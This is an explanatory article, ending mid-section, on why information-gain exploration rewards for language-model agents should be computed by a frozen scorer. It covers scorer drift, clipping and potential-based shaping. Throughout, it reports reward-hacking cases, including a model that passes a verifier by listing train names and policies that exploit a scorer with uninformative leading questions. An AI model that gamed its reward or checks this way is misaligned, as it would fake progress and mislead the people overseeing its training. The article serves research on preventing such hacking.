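# Computing exploration rewards from a frozen model to limit reward hacking

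## How an agent can raise an exploration reward without learning anything

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behavior to get more of it. Some designers reward an agent for gathering information, which they measure by how much a model's estimate of something hidden has improved. If that model is the network being trained, training changes how the information is measured as well as how the agent behaves. One remedy is to measure with a frozen model, whose weights (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) stay the same throughout training. This is meant to limit reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises without a rise in what the designer wanted it to measure.

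### The parts of the system

Reinforcement learning updates the policy, which is the network that chooses actions. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this setup for a language model. The model is the policy, the text so far is the state, each new token (a word or piece of a word) is an action, and the reward typically comes once, when the text is complete.

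Learning is hard when rewards are rare. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) gives the example of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player scores only on finding an object or reaching the exit of a room. An agent that tries moves more or less at random never gets that far, so it has nothing to learn from. Designers can therefore add an intrinsic reward to the task reward or use it instead. An intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own experience, such as what it has just learned. Aubret and colleagues define the ordinary, extrinsic kind of reward as one that comes from a static function that does not depend on the agent's past experience. An intrinsic reward isn't guaranteed to be static in this sense.

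A reward for gathering information also needs a belief and a scorer. A belief is a probability distribution over something hidden, such as the answer to a question, given what the agent has observed so far. A scorer is the model or procedure that turns a history of actions and observations into a belief. The reward is the information gain, which is how much an action and its result improve the belief. A grounded reward depends on how well the belief matches the true answer, while an ungrounded reward depends only on how certain the belief is.

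Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is one of the two methods that dominate current language-model training, according to Yang and colleagues. It samples a group of attempts at the same problem and gives each a reward. It then subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how much GRPO raises or lowers the probability of the tokens in that attempt. A penalty also keeps the policy close to a reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began.

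*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) reports a clear case of reward hacking in a language model. Its puzzles describe several trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and ask for a rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A program then checks whether the rule labels every train correctly. A model can pass this check without finding a rule if it lists the eastbound trains by name. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B, an open-weight model, for about 500 steps each, changing only the check that supplied the reward. One run used the label check. The other used a stricter check that renames the trains first, so that a list of names fails and a real rule still works. In the label-check run, scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. The label-check score then kept rising while the strict score leveled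 off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale with a maximum of 10. In the strict run, the gap stayed near zero.

### Scorer drift and misleading inputs

The label checker in that experiment was an ordinary program that training did not change. The unearned reward came entirely from the inputs the model gave it. An exploration reward can be exploited in the same way, and if the scorer shares weights with the policy, training can also raise the reward by changing the scorer.

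- **Scorer drift.** Training changes the scorer's weights so that the same history earns more than it did before.
- **Misleading inputs.** The policy produces a history that the scorer misreads, and the scorer, without any change to its weights, reports an improvement that the evidence does not support.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar distinction for agents in general, between tampering with the reward function and tampering with the information that reaches it. Its running example is a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. One number sets the reward for each diamond and another sets the reward for each rock. Each number is on a floor tile and switches between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on that tile. The designer wants diamonds, but the best strategy for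 an agent that maximizes observed reward is to set both numbers to +1 and then collect everything.

The grid world is a close but not exact parallel to a shared network. In the grid world, the agent changes its reward function by acting, which raises its reward later in the same episode. In a network that serves as both policy and scorer, the training algorithm makes the change, so the agent needs neither a plan nor access to its reward function. Everitt and colleagues also leave out what they call gaming, where an agent exploits a badly designed reward without interfering with the reward process. Here "misleading inputs" includes gaming, because in both cases the scorer's weights don't change and freezing them makes no difference.

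Misleading inputs were a problem for exploration rewards long before language models. An agent rewarded for surprise can keep watching a source of pure noise, because noise never becomes predictable. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the noisy TV problem. In the cruder language-model version, some methods count improbable tokens as novel, and Yang and colleagues point out that a model can inflate such a score by writing incoherent text.

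These exploits can be hard to detect from the outside. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies training in which answers are rewarded for meeting a list of criteria. Models that hacked their scores did worse than a clean baseline on benchmarks from the domain they had trained on, but some lost very little on general tests such as Arena-Hard, where a language model picks the better of two answers. A speculative explanation is that the hacks happened to match the judging model's preferences. If so, a second scorer with the same bias is a poor check on the first.

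### What the gradient contains

The case for freezing starts from a piece of calculus. Let $h$ be a history, $p_\theta(h)$ the probability of that history when a policy with weights $\theta$ is acting, and $R(h)$ the reward. Training tries to raise the expected reward

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(h)] = \sum_h p_\theta(h)\,R(h).$$

If $R$ does not depend on $\theta$, the gradient (the direction in weight space that raises $J$ fastest) is

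$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(h)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(h)\big].$$

The standard formula for updating the weights makes each sampled history more probable in proportion to its reward. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *REAL* that this formula assumes the reward does not depend on the policy's weights. The usual set-up meets this assumption because the policy and the reward have separate parameters, as in the objective in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

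Now let the policy's own network be the scorer, so that the reward becomes $R_\theta(h)$. Both factors in the sum depend on $\theta$, and the product rule gives

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(h)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(h)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla R_\theta(h)\big].$$

Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) proved the general form of this result in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*. The left-hand part, the policy term, changes what the agent does. The right-hand part, the scorer term, changes the weights so that the same histories score higher, which is the most direct form of scorer drift.

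The scorer term can be useful, and Zhang and colleagues keep it on purpose. They train a language model to grade answers, with a reward based on the squared distance between the model's expected score and the true one. Because the system is meant to predict accurately and the true score is known, the scorer term amounts to ordinary supervised learning. On Qwen3-32B, their method raised the Pearson correlation with the true scores by 8.4 points over a supervised baseline. An exploration reward, however, is meant to produce better actions, and a scorer term can raise the reward without them. If the reward is also ungrounded, the scorer term pushes toward certainty whether or not the agent has found anything.

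The simplest defense is stop-gradient, which treats the reward as a constant when computing the update. GRPO as normally written already does this, because it converts rewards to plain numbers before using them. Other systems apply stop-gradient to only part of the reward. *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards* (2026) rewards each reasoning step by the rise in the log-probability of the correct answer, and applies stop-gradient to the log-probability before the step (the baseline) but not to the one after it. The stated purpose is to prevent reward hacking through the baseline, which training could otherwise lower to increase the reward.

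Applied to the whole reward, stop-gradient deletes the scorer term. The weights remain shared, though. Suppose an update moves them from $\theta$ to $\theta + \eta g$, where $g$ is the policy term and $\eta$ a small step size. To first order, the reward for an unchanged history $h$ then shifts by

$$R_{\theta+\eta g}(h) - R_\theta(h) \approx \eta\,\nabla R_\theta(h)\cdot g.$$

That product need not be zero when the same weights choose the actions and report the beliefs. Stop-gradient removes the steady upward push. The remaining drift is a side effect and can go up or down. But if it happens to favor some kind of history, the policy term will reinforce the actions that lead to it.

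The harm from drift depends partly on the training method. GRPO compares attempts within a group, so if drift adds the same amount to every attempt's reward, the advantages do not change. The policy then learns what it would have learned without drift, even though the reward curve rises. Drift distorts behavior only when it raises the reward for some histories more than others. An observer who sees only the rising curve cannot distinguish these two cases from each other or from real progress.

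### Live, lagged and frozen scorers

Write $\theta_k$ for the policy's weights after update $k$ and $\phi_k$ for the scorer's. Four arrangements recur.

| Arrangement | Scorer weights | Update follows the derivative through the reward? | Reward for the same history later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | $\phi_k = \theta_k$ | Yes | Changes, with a direct upward push |
| Live with stop-gradient | $\phi_k = \theta_k$ | No | Changes as a side effect |
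| Lagged | $\phi_k = \tau\phi_{k-1} + (1-\tau)\theta_k$ | No | Changes after a delay |
| Frozen | $\phi_k = \phi_0$ | There is none to follow | Stays the same |

The lagged scorer is an exponential moving average of past policy weights, with a decay coefficient $\tau$ just below 1. It smooths out jitter but still follows a steady trend. If the policy's weights move by the same amount at every update, the average settles $\tau/(1-\tau)$ updates behind them and then moves at the same speed. With $\tau = 0.99$, the lag is 99 updates, which is short in a run of several thousand.

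A frozen scorer can be a copy of the starting policy or a different model. GRPO's reference model is convenient because it is already in memory. *CIGPO* (2026) uses it to reward a model for reading documents, scoring each turn by how much the new passage raises the log-probability that the reference model gives to the correct answer. The paper gives three reasons for this choice: consistency with the rest of GRPO, reproducible measurements, and avoiding "non-stationary reward drift as the policy updates". However, an iterative version of GRPO resets the reference model to the current policy at the start of each outer round, so a scorer borrowed from that version would be frozen only between resets.

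Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a frozen model in *EDIT* for similar reasons. Their system marks exam answers, and part of its reward depends on how far the model's belief about the final mark strays from the correct mark during the reasoning. They measure that belief with a fixed checkpoint to keep the signal stationary, reduce computation and prevent reward hacking. They also report only a small divergence between the trained policy and the frozen one, which suggests that the frozen model's belief remained a fair approximation of the policy's own. This does not show how far the policy's belief would have moved if the reward had been computed from the live model, because changes in the live model's belief could not increase the reward in their setup.

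The penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference model gives some protection against drift even when the model that computes the reward isn't frozen. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes preventing reward hacking as the purpose of that penalty and notes that some recent systems omit it. The penalty acts on the tokens the policy writes, so it only indirectly constrains beliefs that designers elicit from the same network with a different prompt.

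A language model's beliefs can change during an episode even when its weights are frozen. Amayuelas and colleagues describe a language model in use as a fixed map from context to a distribution over the next token, so its output changes when a new observation enters the context. A frozen scorer can therefore start an episode with its probability spread over several answers, grow confident as evidence arrives, and repeat exactly the same changes if someone replays the episode a week later. Amayuelas and colleagues reserve the word "curiosity" for systems whose model of the environment itself improves through interaction. They regard a fixed map as a shortcoming in an agent, but it is what a designer wants in a measuring instrument.

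### An example with four boxes

An object sits in one of four boxes, each equally likely. The scorer begins with a probability of 1/4 on each box, which is 2 bits of uncertainty, and the reward is the number of bits an action removes. The agent can take three actions.

The agent can hold a detector over box 1. The detector beeps with probability 0.9 if the object is there and 0.1 if it is not. After a beep, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.75 for box 1 and 1/12 for each of the other three boxes, and the reward is 0.79 bits. If the detector stays silent, the reward is 0.25 bits. Beeps occur 30 percent of the time, so the average reward is 0.41 bits, which is exactly how much information the detector supplies on average.

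An agent can press a dead button, which returns an empty reply. A frozen scorer that starts out correct keeps its belief at 1/4 for each of the four boxes, so the reward stays at zero throughout training. A live scorer starts with the same belief, but its weights can change. Let $z$ be the amount by which they tilt the belief toward box 1 after an empty reply, so that the probability of box 1 is $p = e^z/(e^z+3)$. The derivative of the reward with respect to $z$, in natural units, is $z\,p(1-p)$. This is zero at $z=0$, so a perfectly even belief stays even, but any tilt toward box 1 makes the derivative positive, and following it increases the tilt. When $p$ reaches 0.75, pressing the dead button earns 0.79 bits. Stop-gradient removes this gradient, but $z$ can still change because the weights that determine it also choose the agent's actions and change whenever those actions do.

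The agent can also ask an attendant, "It's in box 1, isn't it?" This attendant says yes to everything, so the answer carries no information. But the scorer was trained on conversations in which people answered honestly, so it treats a yes like a beep and gives a reward of 0.79 bits every time.

| Action | Information supplied | Reward, frozen scorer | Reward, live scorer after drift |
|---|---|---|---|
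| Detector on box 1 | 0.41 bits on average | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Dead button | 0 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Leading question | 0 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

For simplicity, the live scorer in the last column has drifted only in how it scores empty replies. Freezing the scorer corrects the middle row but does not change the bottom one. The leading question still earns nearly twice as much as the detector under the frozen scorer, so a policy that maximizes reward will learn to ask it.

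*On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) also compares scorers, using real agents. It holds an agent's actions fixed and changes only how the resulting observations are turned into a belief, using either the agent's own updates or those of hand-written rules or a stronger reasoning model. Good choices of action correlated only weakly with reward under the agent's own updates, because its belief failed to absorb the information it received. The correlation was much stronger under the better updaters. So a poor scorer can also fail to reward good actions, and freezing it makes that fault permanent.

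Grounding the reward protects against leading questions, which freezing the model does not. Suppose the reward is the change in the log-probability of the box that actually holds the object. A leading question that raises the probability of box 1 to 0.75 without evidence then earns 1.58 bits in the quarter of cases where the object is there and loses 1.58 bits in the rest, for an average loss of 0.79 bits. The detector still gains 0.41 bits on average. The protection fails if the policy has already learned the answer, perhaps because the same problem has come up many times in training. The agent can then name the right box in its leading question and earn 1.58 bits from a frozen, grounded scorer without learning anything from the attendant.

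## How information gain is turned into a reward

### Three formulas

Let $b_t$ be the scorer's belief after turn $t$, $b_t(x)$ the probability of possibility $x$ under that belief, and $x^*$ the true answer. Designers measure the improvement from one turn in three main ways.

**Entropy reduction** is the number of bits of uncertainty that the turn removes:

$$r_t^{H} = H(b_{t-1}) - H(b_t), \qquad H(b) = -\sum_x b(x)\log_2 b(x).$$

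*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) defines information gain this way for an agent that is learning how its environment works.

**Divergence** (in full, Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the belief has moved, and is never negative:

$$r_t^{D} = \sum_x b_t(x)\log_2\frac{b_t(x)}{b_{t-1}(x)}.$$

Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, write expected information gain as the average of this quantity over possible observations.

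**Log-probability gain** looks only at the probability of the truth:

$$r_t^{L} = \log_2 b_t(x^*) - \log_2 b_{t-1}(x^*).$$

Of these rewards, only log-probability gain is grounded.

The four boxes show how the formulas differ. The detector's first beep raises the probability of box 1 from 1/4 to 3/4. Entropy reduction and divergence are both 0.79 bits, but they agree only because the starting belief was even. If the agent holds the detector over box 1 again, a second beep raises the probability of box 1 to about 0.96. Silence cancels the first beep and returns the probability of each box to 1/4.

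| Second reading | Chance | Entropy reduction | Divergence | Log-probability gain, object in box 1 | Log-probability gain, object elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beep | 0.7 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.36 | −2.81 |
| Silence | 0.3 | −0.79 | 0.79 | −1.58 | 1.58 |

Silence here gives the agent a reward of −0.79 bits under entropy reduction and +0.79 bits under divergence. Under log-probability gain, the reward depends on whether the first beep was a false alarm. But the average reward is 0.41 bits under all three formulas when each case is weighted by how often it occurs.

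The agreement follows from Bayes' rule in two steps. After a given reading, a correct scorer's belief $b_t$ is the actual distribution of the truth. Averaging log-probability gain over the truth therefore means weighting each possibility by $b_t(x)$, which gives the divergence formula. For the other step, rewrite divergence as

$$r_t^{D} = -H(b_t) - \sum_x b_t(x)\log_2 b_{t-1}(x).$$

If beliefs are updated correctly, the probability-weighted average of the possible new beliefs equals the old belief. In expectation, we can therefore replace $b_t$ with $b_{t-1}$ in the last sum, which becomes $H(b_{t-1})$, and the result is the expected reduction in entropy.

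Both steps fail when the scorer is wrong about how observations arise, and a language model used as a scorer is not guaranteed to be right about this. For example, the scorer assigns some probability to a "no" from the attendant who always says yes, so its updated beliefs do not average to its starting beliefs. This is why the leading question earns a reward under entropy reduction and divergence but loses reward on average under log-probability gain.

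### What the turns of an episode add up to

Without discounting, entropy reductions telescope. Each intermediate entropy appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so over $T$ turns only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t^{H} = H(b_0) - H(b_T), \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t^{L} = \log_2 b_T(x^*) - \log_2 b_0(x^*).$$

The total reward for an episode therefore depends only on the change from the first belief to the last. With four equally likely boxes, the total cannot exceed 2 bits under either formula, no matter how long the episode runs or how badly the actions mislead the scorer.

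Total divergence has no such cap on a single run. A beep followed by silence earns 0.79 bits for each observation, although the belief ends where it began. Under correct Bayesian updating, the average total equals the average entropy reduction, so an agent can't gain in the long run by moving the belief back and forth. But a policy that had learned to move a poor scorer's belief back and forth with worthless messages could collect divergence indefinitely.

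Other measures of belief movement fail even when the updating is perfect. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, construct a problem with four hidden fair bits, which give sixteen possible worlds. The first option reveals all four bits at once. The second reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. Information gain is higher for the first option, at 4 bits compared with 3. A reward equal to the sum of absolute changes in probability is higher for the second, because each reveal halves the possibilities and scores 1, for a total of 3, while revealing all four bits at once scores 1.875.

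Telescoping also affects which actions get credit. Some actions reveal nothing themselves but make later ones informative, and a reward based only on immediate gain gives them zero. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, tested this in a simulated diagnosis task with 32 diseases and 25 tests. Most of the tests are useful in only one of three contexts, and one test reveals the context but nothing about the disease. The researchers trained one version of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on the gain from its next test and another on the gain from its next two. After one test, the two-step model identified the disease in 3.1 percent of cases and the one-step model in 5.2 percent. After five tests, the two-step model reached 75.0 percent and the one-step model 30.2 percent. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the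 task was designed to require looking ahead. The same group found much smaller benefits from looking ahead in the guessing game Twenty Questions.

### Potential-based shaping

Rewards made of differences have a longer history in reinforcement learning, where they keep a designer's hints from distorting the task. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a well-known failure from 1998. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm were training a simulated bicycle to reach a goal, and rewarded it for driving toward the goal without penalizing it for driving away. The bicycle learned to circle near its starting point, at a radius of 20 to 50 meters, and earned the reward each time it moved toward the goal.

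Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the standard remedy. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds to the task reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the number a reward is multiplied by for each turn of delay. A bicycle that returns to its starting point now loses on the retreat what it earned on the approach. Ng and colleagues proved that the optimal policies are the same with or without the added reward, and that no other kind of added reward guarantees this in every environment. Wiewiora (2011) gives another reason the addition is harmless. A learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with value estimates raised by the potential, so shaping acts like a change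 to the initial estimates, which experience can correct.

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs* (Eck, Soh and colleagues, 2013) applies potential-based shaping to agents that cannot see the full state and act on a belief about it. The potential is a function of the belief, and one version measures how certain the belief is. The paper tests this on RockSample, a grid where an agent checks rocks of unknown quality, earns 10 points for sampling a good one, loses 10 for a bad one, and earns 10 for leaving. An agent that plans only a few moves ahead tends to leave for the sure 10 points. Shaping raised the score, measured without the shaping reward, at the shortest planning horizons and never lowered it significantly. The largest improvement came from a potential written for this task, which favored forming firm beliefs about the rocks before leaving, while the potential based on general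 certainty helped less.

If the potential is $\Phi(b) = -H(b)$ and $\gamma = 1$, the shaping formula is exactly entropy reduction. An information-gain reward may still distort a task, because it often fails to meet the conditions under which the theorem rules out distortion.

In the undiscounted case, Klassen explains, the potential must be zero in the state where the episode ends. If a designer applied that rule to information gain, measured from a starting potential of zero, the agent would earn 0.79 bits for the beep and lose them at the end, so the information reward would total zero under every policy. Most designers don't want this, because they want to reward the final belief. But without the rule, the reward changes the objective, and an agent may keep investigating after it knows enough to act. Telescoping still limits this effect. If opening the right box is worth 1 point and each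 bit is worth 0.1, entropy reduction can add at most 0.2 points to an episode.

The potential must also be a fixed function. If the scorer's weights change during an episode, the same history can have one potential at the end of a turn and another at the start of the next, and the difference stays in the total as reward that no action produced. A frozen scorer prevents this, but so does a live scorer that uses one set of weights for the whole episode, so telescoping within an episode is not unique to freezing. The theorem compares policies under a given reward, so it does not cover scorer drift between updates.

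### Paying for the level, and clipping the losses

Two common changes to the formula remove the cap on an episode's total, even with a frozen scorer.

Rewarding the belief's level at every turn, instead of its change, biases how long the agent continues. Suppose the reward in the four-box problem is the certainty reached so far, $2 - H(b_t)$, which is 0.79 bits after one beep. An agent that then presses the dead button nine times collects 0.79 bits on each of the ten turns, or 7.9 in all, for a single useful reading. The bias reverses when the level is negative. The log-probability of the truth is never positive, so rewarding it at every turn penalizes each extra turn and favors stopping early.

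Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (*BAMDP Shaping*, 2025) observed the same bias in Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car in a valley must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to reach a flag. The task gives a reward of −1 per step, and the episode ends at the flag or after 200 steps. When the researchers added a bonus for the car's current distance from the bottom, it climbed higher early in training but eventually learned to avoid the flag, because reaching it would have ended the bonus. Using the distance as a potential prevented this exploit, but the bonus no longer helped, perhaps because the car lost reward whenever it rolled back to gather speed.

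Sometimes a method deliberately rewards how certain the agent is, rather than how much certainty it gains. Rhinehart and colleagues want an agent that makes its surroundings predictable and keeps them that way. In their two-room test, particles drift around one room until the agent tags them, which stops them. An agent rewarded for information gain found the particles and watched them. The agent trained on the researchers' own objective, which favors beliefs that stay concentrated on the same states over time, also tagged them. Prolonging the episode has no comparable benefit for a question-asking agent, because the hidden answer doesn't change.

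The other change is to set negative rewards to zero, so that the reward becomes $\max(0, r_t)$. This is done because a sensible question can get an unlucky answer, as when the detector stays silent over the right box, and it seems unfair to punish the agent for asking. Delta Belief-RL, a method for question-asking agents covered in a later section, clips its reward this way.

Clipping recreates the incentive from the bicycle example. Suppose the agent asks the attendant, "It's in box 1, isn't it?" and then, "It isn't in box 1, is it?", and the attendant says yes both times. If the scorer treats the first answer like a beep and the second like silence, its probability for box 1 rises from 1/4 to 3/4 and then returns to 1/4. Under log-probability gain without clipping, the two questions earn a total of zero. With clipping, they earn 1.58 bits wherever the object is. If the object is in box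 1, the agent earns the 1.58 bits when that box's probability rises and isn't penalized when it falls. If the object is in another box, that box's probability first falls to 1/12 without penalty, and the agent earns the 1.58 bits when it recovers to 1/4. The agent can then repeat the questions for more reward. Clipping therefore removes the protection that grounding gave against leading questions, and freezing the scorer doesn't prevent this.

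### When the agent's knowledge is part of the state

The original shaping theorem covers potentials that depend on the environment's state, but an exploration reward depends on what the agent already knows, so the same move earns less the second time. Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024) point out in *MaxInfoRL* that this makes information gain nonstationary. They add that practitioners, including themselves, usually treat it as an ordinary reward anyway.

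Lidayan and colleagues deal with the problem by counting the agent's knowledge as part of the state. They use a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, a model in which the agent starts out unsure which environment it is in and each state includes the entire history of actions, observations and task rewards. Information gain is then a function of the state, and the shaping reward becomes $\gamma\Phi(h_t) - \Phi(h_{t-1})$, where $h_t$ is the history so far.

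Their main theorem concerns meta-learning, where the agent being trained is a learning procedure that faces a new environment each time. They prove that an added reward preserves the best procedure in every such problem if and only if it has this potential-based form. The proof again uses a telescoping sum that reduces to a constant. The sum's final term goes to zero in a discounted problem that runs forever, but it remains in an undiscounted episode with a definite end, so the sum still depends on the agent's final belief.

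The researchers tested the theorem on a slot machine with two arms that paid out with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, allowing ten pulls per game. An untrained learner explores too much, so they encouraged it to stay with the first arm that paid. Using the number of pulls on that arm as a potential sped up learning and left the final strategy optimal. When they used the number directly as a reward, the learner stayed with the first arm that paid even if it was the bad one.

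Ordinary reinforcement learning trains one policy for one environment, and the potential at the end of an episode depends on what the policy did. For this case, Lidayan and colleagues prove separately that if the potential is bounded and never falls during training, its increases eventually become too small to favor a worse policy by more than any chosen margin. In one example, only one of 100 levers gives a reward, and the potential is the number of different levers tried so far. The agent tried more levers than it would have otherwise and still settled on the right one. When it instead received a bonus for varying its recent pulls, it alternated between the right lever and useless ones.

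Lidayan and colleagues list information gain among the rewards that naturally fit this result, but a scorer's certainty can fall on a particular history, as it does when silence follows a beep. Using a running maximum solves this problem. In Mountain Car, they used a smoothed version of the greatest distance reached so far, and the car learned to reach the flag sooner without avoiding it. A running maximum is also safer than clipping, because an agent rewarded only when its belief in the truth exceeds the highest value so far in the episode is not penalized for bad luck and can be rewarded for the same rise only once.

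Question-asking agents pose a harder problem because the hidden answer changes with every episode. The scorer's belief returns to its starting point each time, so the potential falls at every reset and the reward never fades. Caron and colleagues prove that information-gain bonuses shrink to zero once an agent is sufficiently certain of how its environment works, but their result concerns knowledge that accumulates over training. The hidden answer is new in each episode, so information about it is worth as many bits at the end of training as at the start.

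Lidayan and colleagues also propose a way to make a curiosity bonus resistant to the noisy TV problem. They measure novelty with a fixed model, and progress by the best accuracy so far on a fixed set of examples. The model and the examples can both be refreshed between batches of updates, as long as neither changes within an episode. By this account, the mathematics of reward shaping doesn't require the model to be frozen permanently.

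### Expected and realized gain

The formulas so far score the answer that the agent actually received. A designer can instead score the question, by averaging over every answer it might have drawn. Kriz and colleagues compared these approaches. In their system, a model of the game that does not depend on the policy turns answers into beliefs. It consists of a fixed list of candidates, all equally likely at the start, and a likelihood $p(y \mid x, a)$, the probability of answer $y$ to question $a$ if the hidden item is $x$. Bayes' rule then gives the realized gain as

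$$r_t^{\text{real}} = \log_2\frac{p(y_t \mid x^*, a_t)}{\sum_x b_{t-1}(x)\,p(y_t \mid x, a_t)},$$

which is the log-probability gain in another form. The expected gain averages the same expression over candidates and answers:

$$r_t^{\text{exp}} = \sum_x b_{t-1}(x)\sum_y p(y \mid x, a_t)\,\log_2\frac{p(y \mid x, a_t)}{\sum_{x'} b_{t-1}(x')\,p(y \mid x', a_t)}.$$

For the second detector reading, the realized gain can range from −2.81 to 1.58 bits, while the expected gain is always 0.41 bits. If the scorer's model is correct, the realized gain averages out to the expected gain. But the expected gain doesn't depend on the outcome of the reading, so it gives a steadier training signal and makes clipping unnecessary.

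Kriz and colleagues trained Gemma-4-E4B-it, a small open-weight model, to play Twenty Questions with a list of 200 animals, using GPT-5 to supply the likelihoods of "yes", "no" and "maybe". The model trained on expected gain identified 43.3 percent of animals within 20 questions, against 34.0 percent for the model trained on realized gain. It also gained more information per question, 0.330 nats against 0.290 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). It did better on plants and countries too, which neither model had trained on, but worse on celebrities, where it solved 17.3 percent against 23.3 percent. The repeats vary the games but not the training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance in a single training run.

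Lower variance may not be the whole explanation. The two rewards have equal averages only when the targets follow the scorer's probabilities, and only 100 of the 200 listed animals served as hidden targets in training. Kriz and colleagues show that otherwise the average realized gain equals the information gained about the actual targets plus a divergence between the distribution of answers that occur and the distribution the scorer predicts. For example, suppose that a tenth of the listed animals are mammals but every training target is a mammal. "Is it a mammal?" then has a realized gain of 3.32 bits in every game, compared with an expected gain of 0.47 bits. The realized gain is high because the scorer gives "yes" a probability of only one tenth, although the answer does not help tell the targets apart.

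Expected gain is only as accurate as the likelihoods used to compute it. If those likelihoods treat the attendant as honest, the scorer will value the leading question at 0.41 bits, the same as the detector, even though the answer gives no information. A grounded reward would correct this error, but expected gain does not. Expected gain also depends on the list of candidates. A scorer whose list contains only mammals gives almost no value to asking whether the animal is a mammal. When Kriz and colleagues restricted both the list and the training targets to 100 mammals, the trained model identified 16.7 percent of animals, compared with 41.3 percent for a model trained on 100 varied animals.

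### A problem that a perfect scorer does not solve

Viteri and colleagues describe a case in which maximizing information gain can select inferior exploration even when the scorer is an exact Bayesian with a fixed prior. A machine has an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At startup, the agent must permanently choose one of two modes. Inspection mode immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring. Play mode keeps showing random digits and colors on a display, and reveals nothing about the alarm. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

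The prior gives probability 1/2 to an alarm that never rings, 1/4 to the shortest delay, 1/8 to the next, and so on, for a total of 2 bits of uncertainty. An agent in play mode eventually hears any alarm that rings, and if the silence continues, the probability it assigns to a later alarm approaches zero. Its average uncertainty also approaches zero. Because the rewards telescope, every policy earns the same total of 2 bits, so the policies that skip inspection tie for best.

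The inspecting agent explores better than the playing agent. Viteri and colleagues compare policies by whether a record from one could be turned into a convincing record from another without knowing which world is real. An inspecting agent's record can be turned into a record from any alternative policy by adding random digits. A playing agent's record cannot be turned into an inspecting agent's, because it lacks the answer that inspection would have given. After any finite silence the alarm might still ring, so in the worst case reconstructing the answer is no better than a coin toss.

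The failure occurs only when there are infinitely many possible worlds and information gain is summed over unlimited time without a discount. Viteri and colleagues prove that with finitely many worlds, each with nonzero prior probability, undiscounted information gain rewards every strict improvement in exploration. In the alarm problem, any finite horizon or any discount factor below 1 makes inspection the unique best choice, because earlier information then counts for more. Discounting also stops the sum of plain entropy reductions from telescoping to a difference that depends only on the first and last beliefs.

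## A tutor rewarded by a frozen model of its student

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, compared six rewards of this kind on a language-model tutor. The tutor cannot see the student's learning style, which a classifier estimates after every exchange. Although the classifier stayed frozen during training, several of the rewards rose without the teaching getting better.

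Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model, trained on people's ratings, scores the chatbot's responses. Wan and colleagues argue that a single reward model averages over users who want different things. The reward for adapting to a user also comes only at the end of a conversation, so it provides little information about which early question helped, and training tends to settle on whatever suits the largest group. Their method, CURIO, adds a reward at every turn for learning about the user.

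### One turn of a lesson

The lessons come from Education Dialogue, a set of simulated conversations in which a teacher explains a topic to a student. CURIO uses four language models (a teacher, a student, a reward model and a classifier) and trains only the teacher. According to Andrew Silva's blog post *deepmind curio*, the first three are versions of Gemma 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, and the classifier is the larger Gemma 7B.

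Suppose the topic is the respiratory system and the student learns best through stories. A turn then goes as follows.

1. The teacher reads the conversation so far and asks how the student usually prefers to learn.
2. The simulated student replies that it learns best through stories.
3. The classifier reads the whole conversation, with a prompt asking which learning style the student has. The probabilities it gives to the possible answers are the belief. In the paper's own illustration, the belief starts at 50 percent for stories and 50 percent for hands-on activities, and the reply moves it to 90 and 10.
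4. A formula turns the old and new beliefs into a reward for the turn. Some of the formulas also use the student's true style, which the researchers know in advance.

After the last turn, the reward model scores the whole conversation once, as in ordinary RLHF, and the teacher is trained on both kinds of reward.

Under Bayes' rule, only the student's reply would count as evidence, not the teacher's own message. If both kinds of student would agree to a proposed activity, their agreement should not change the belief.

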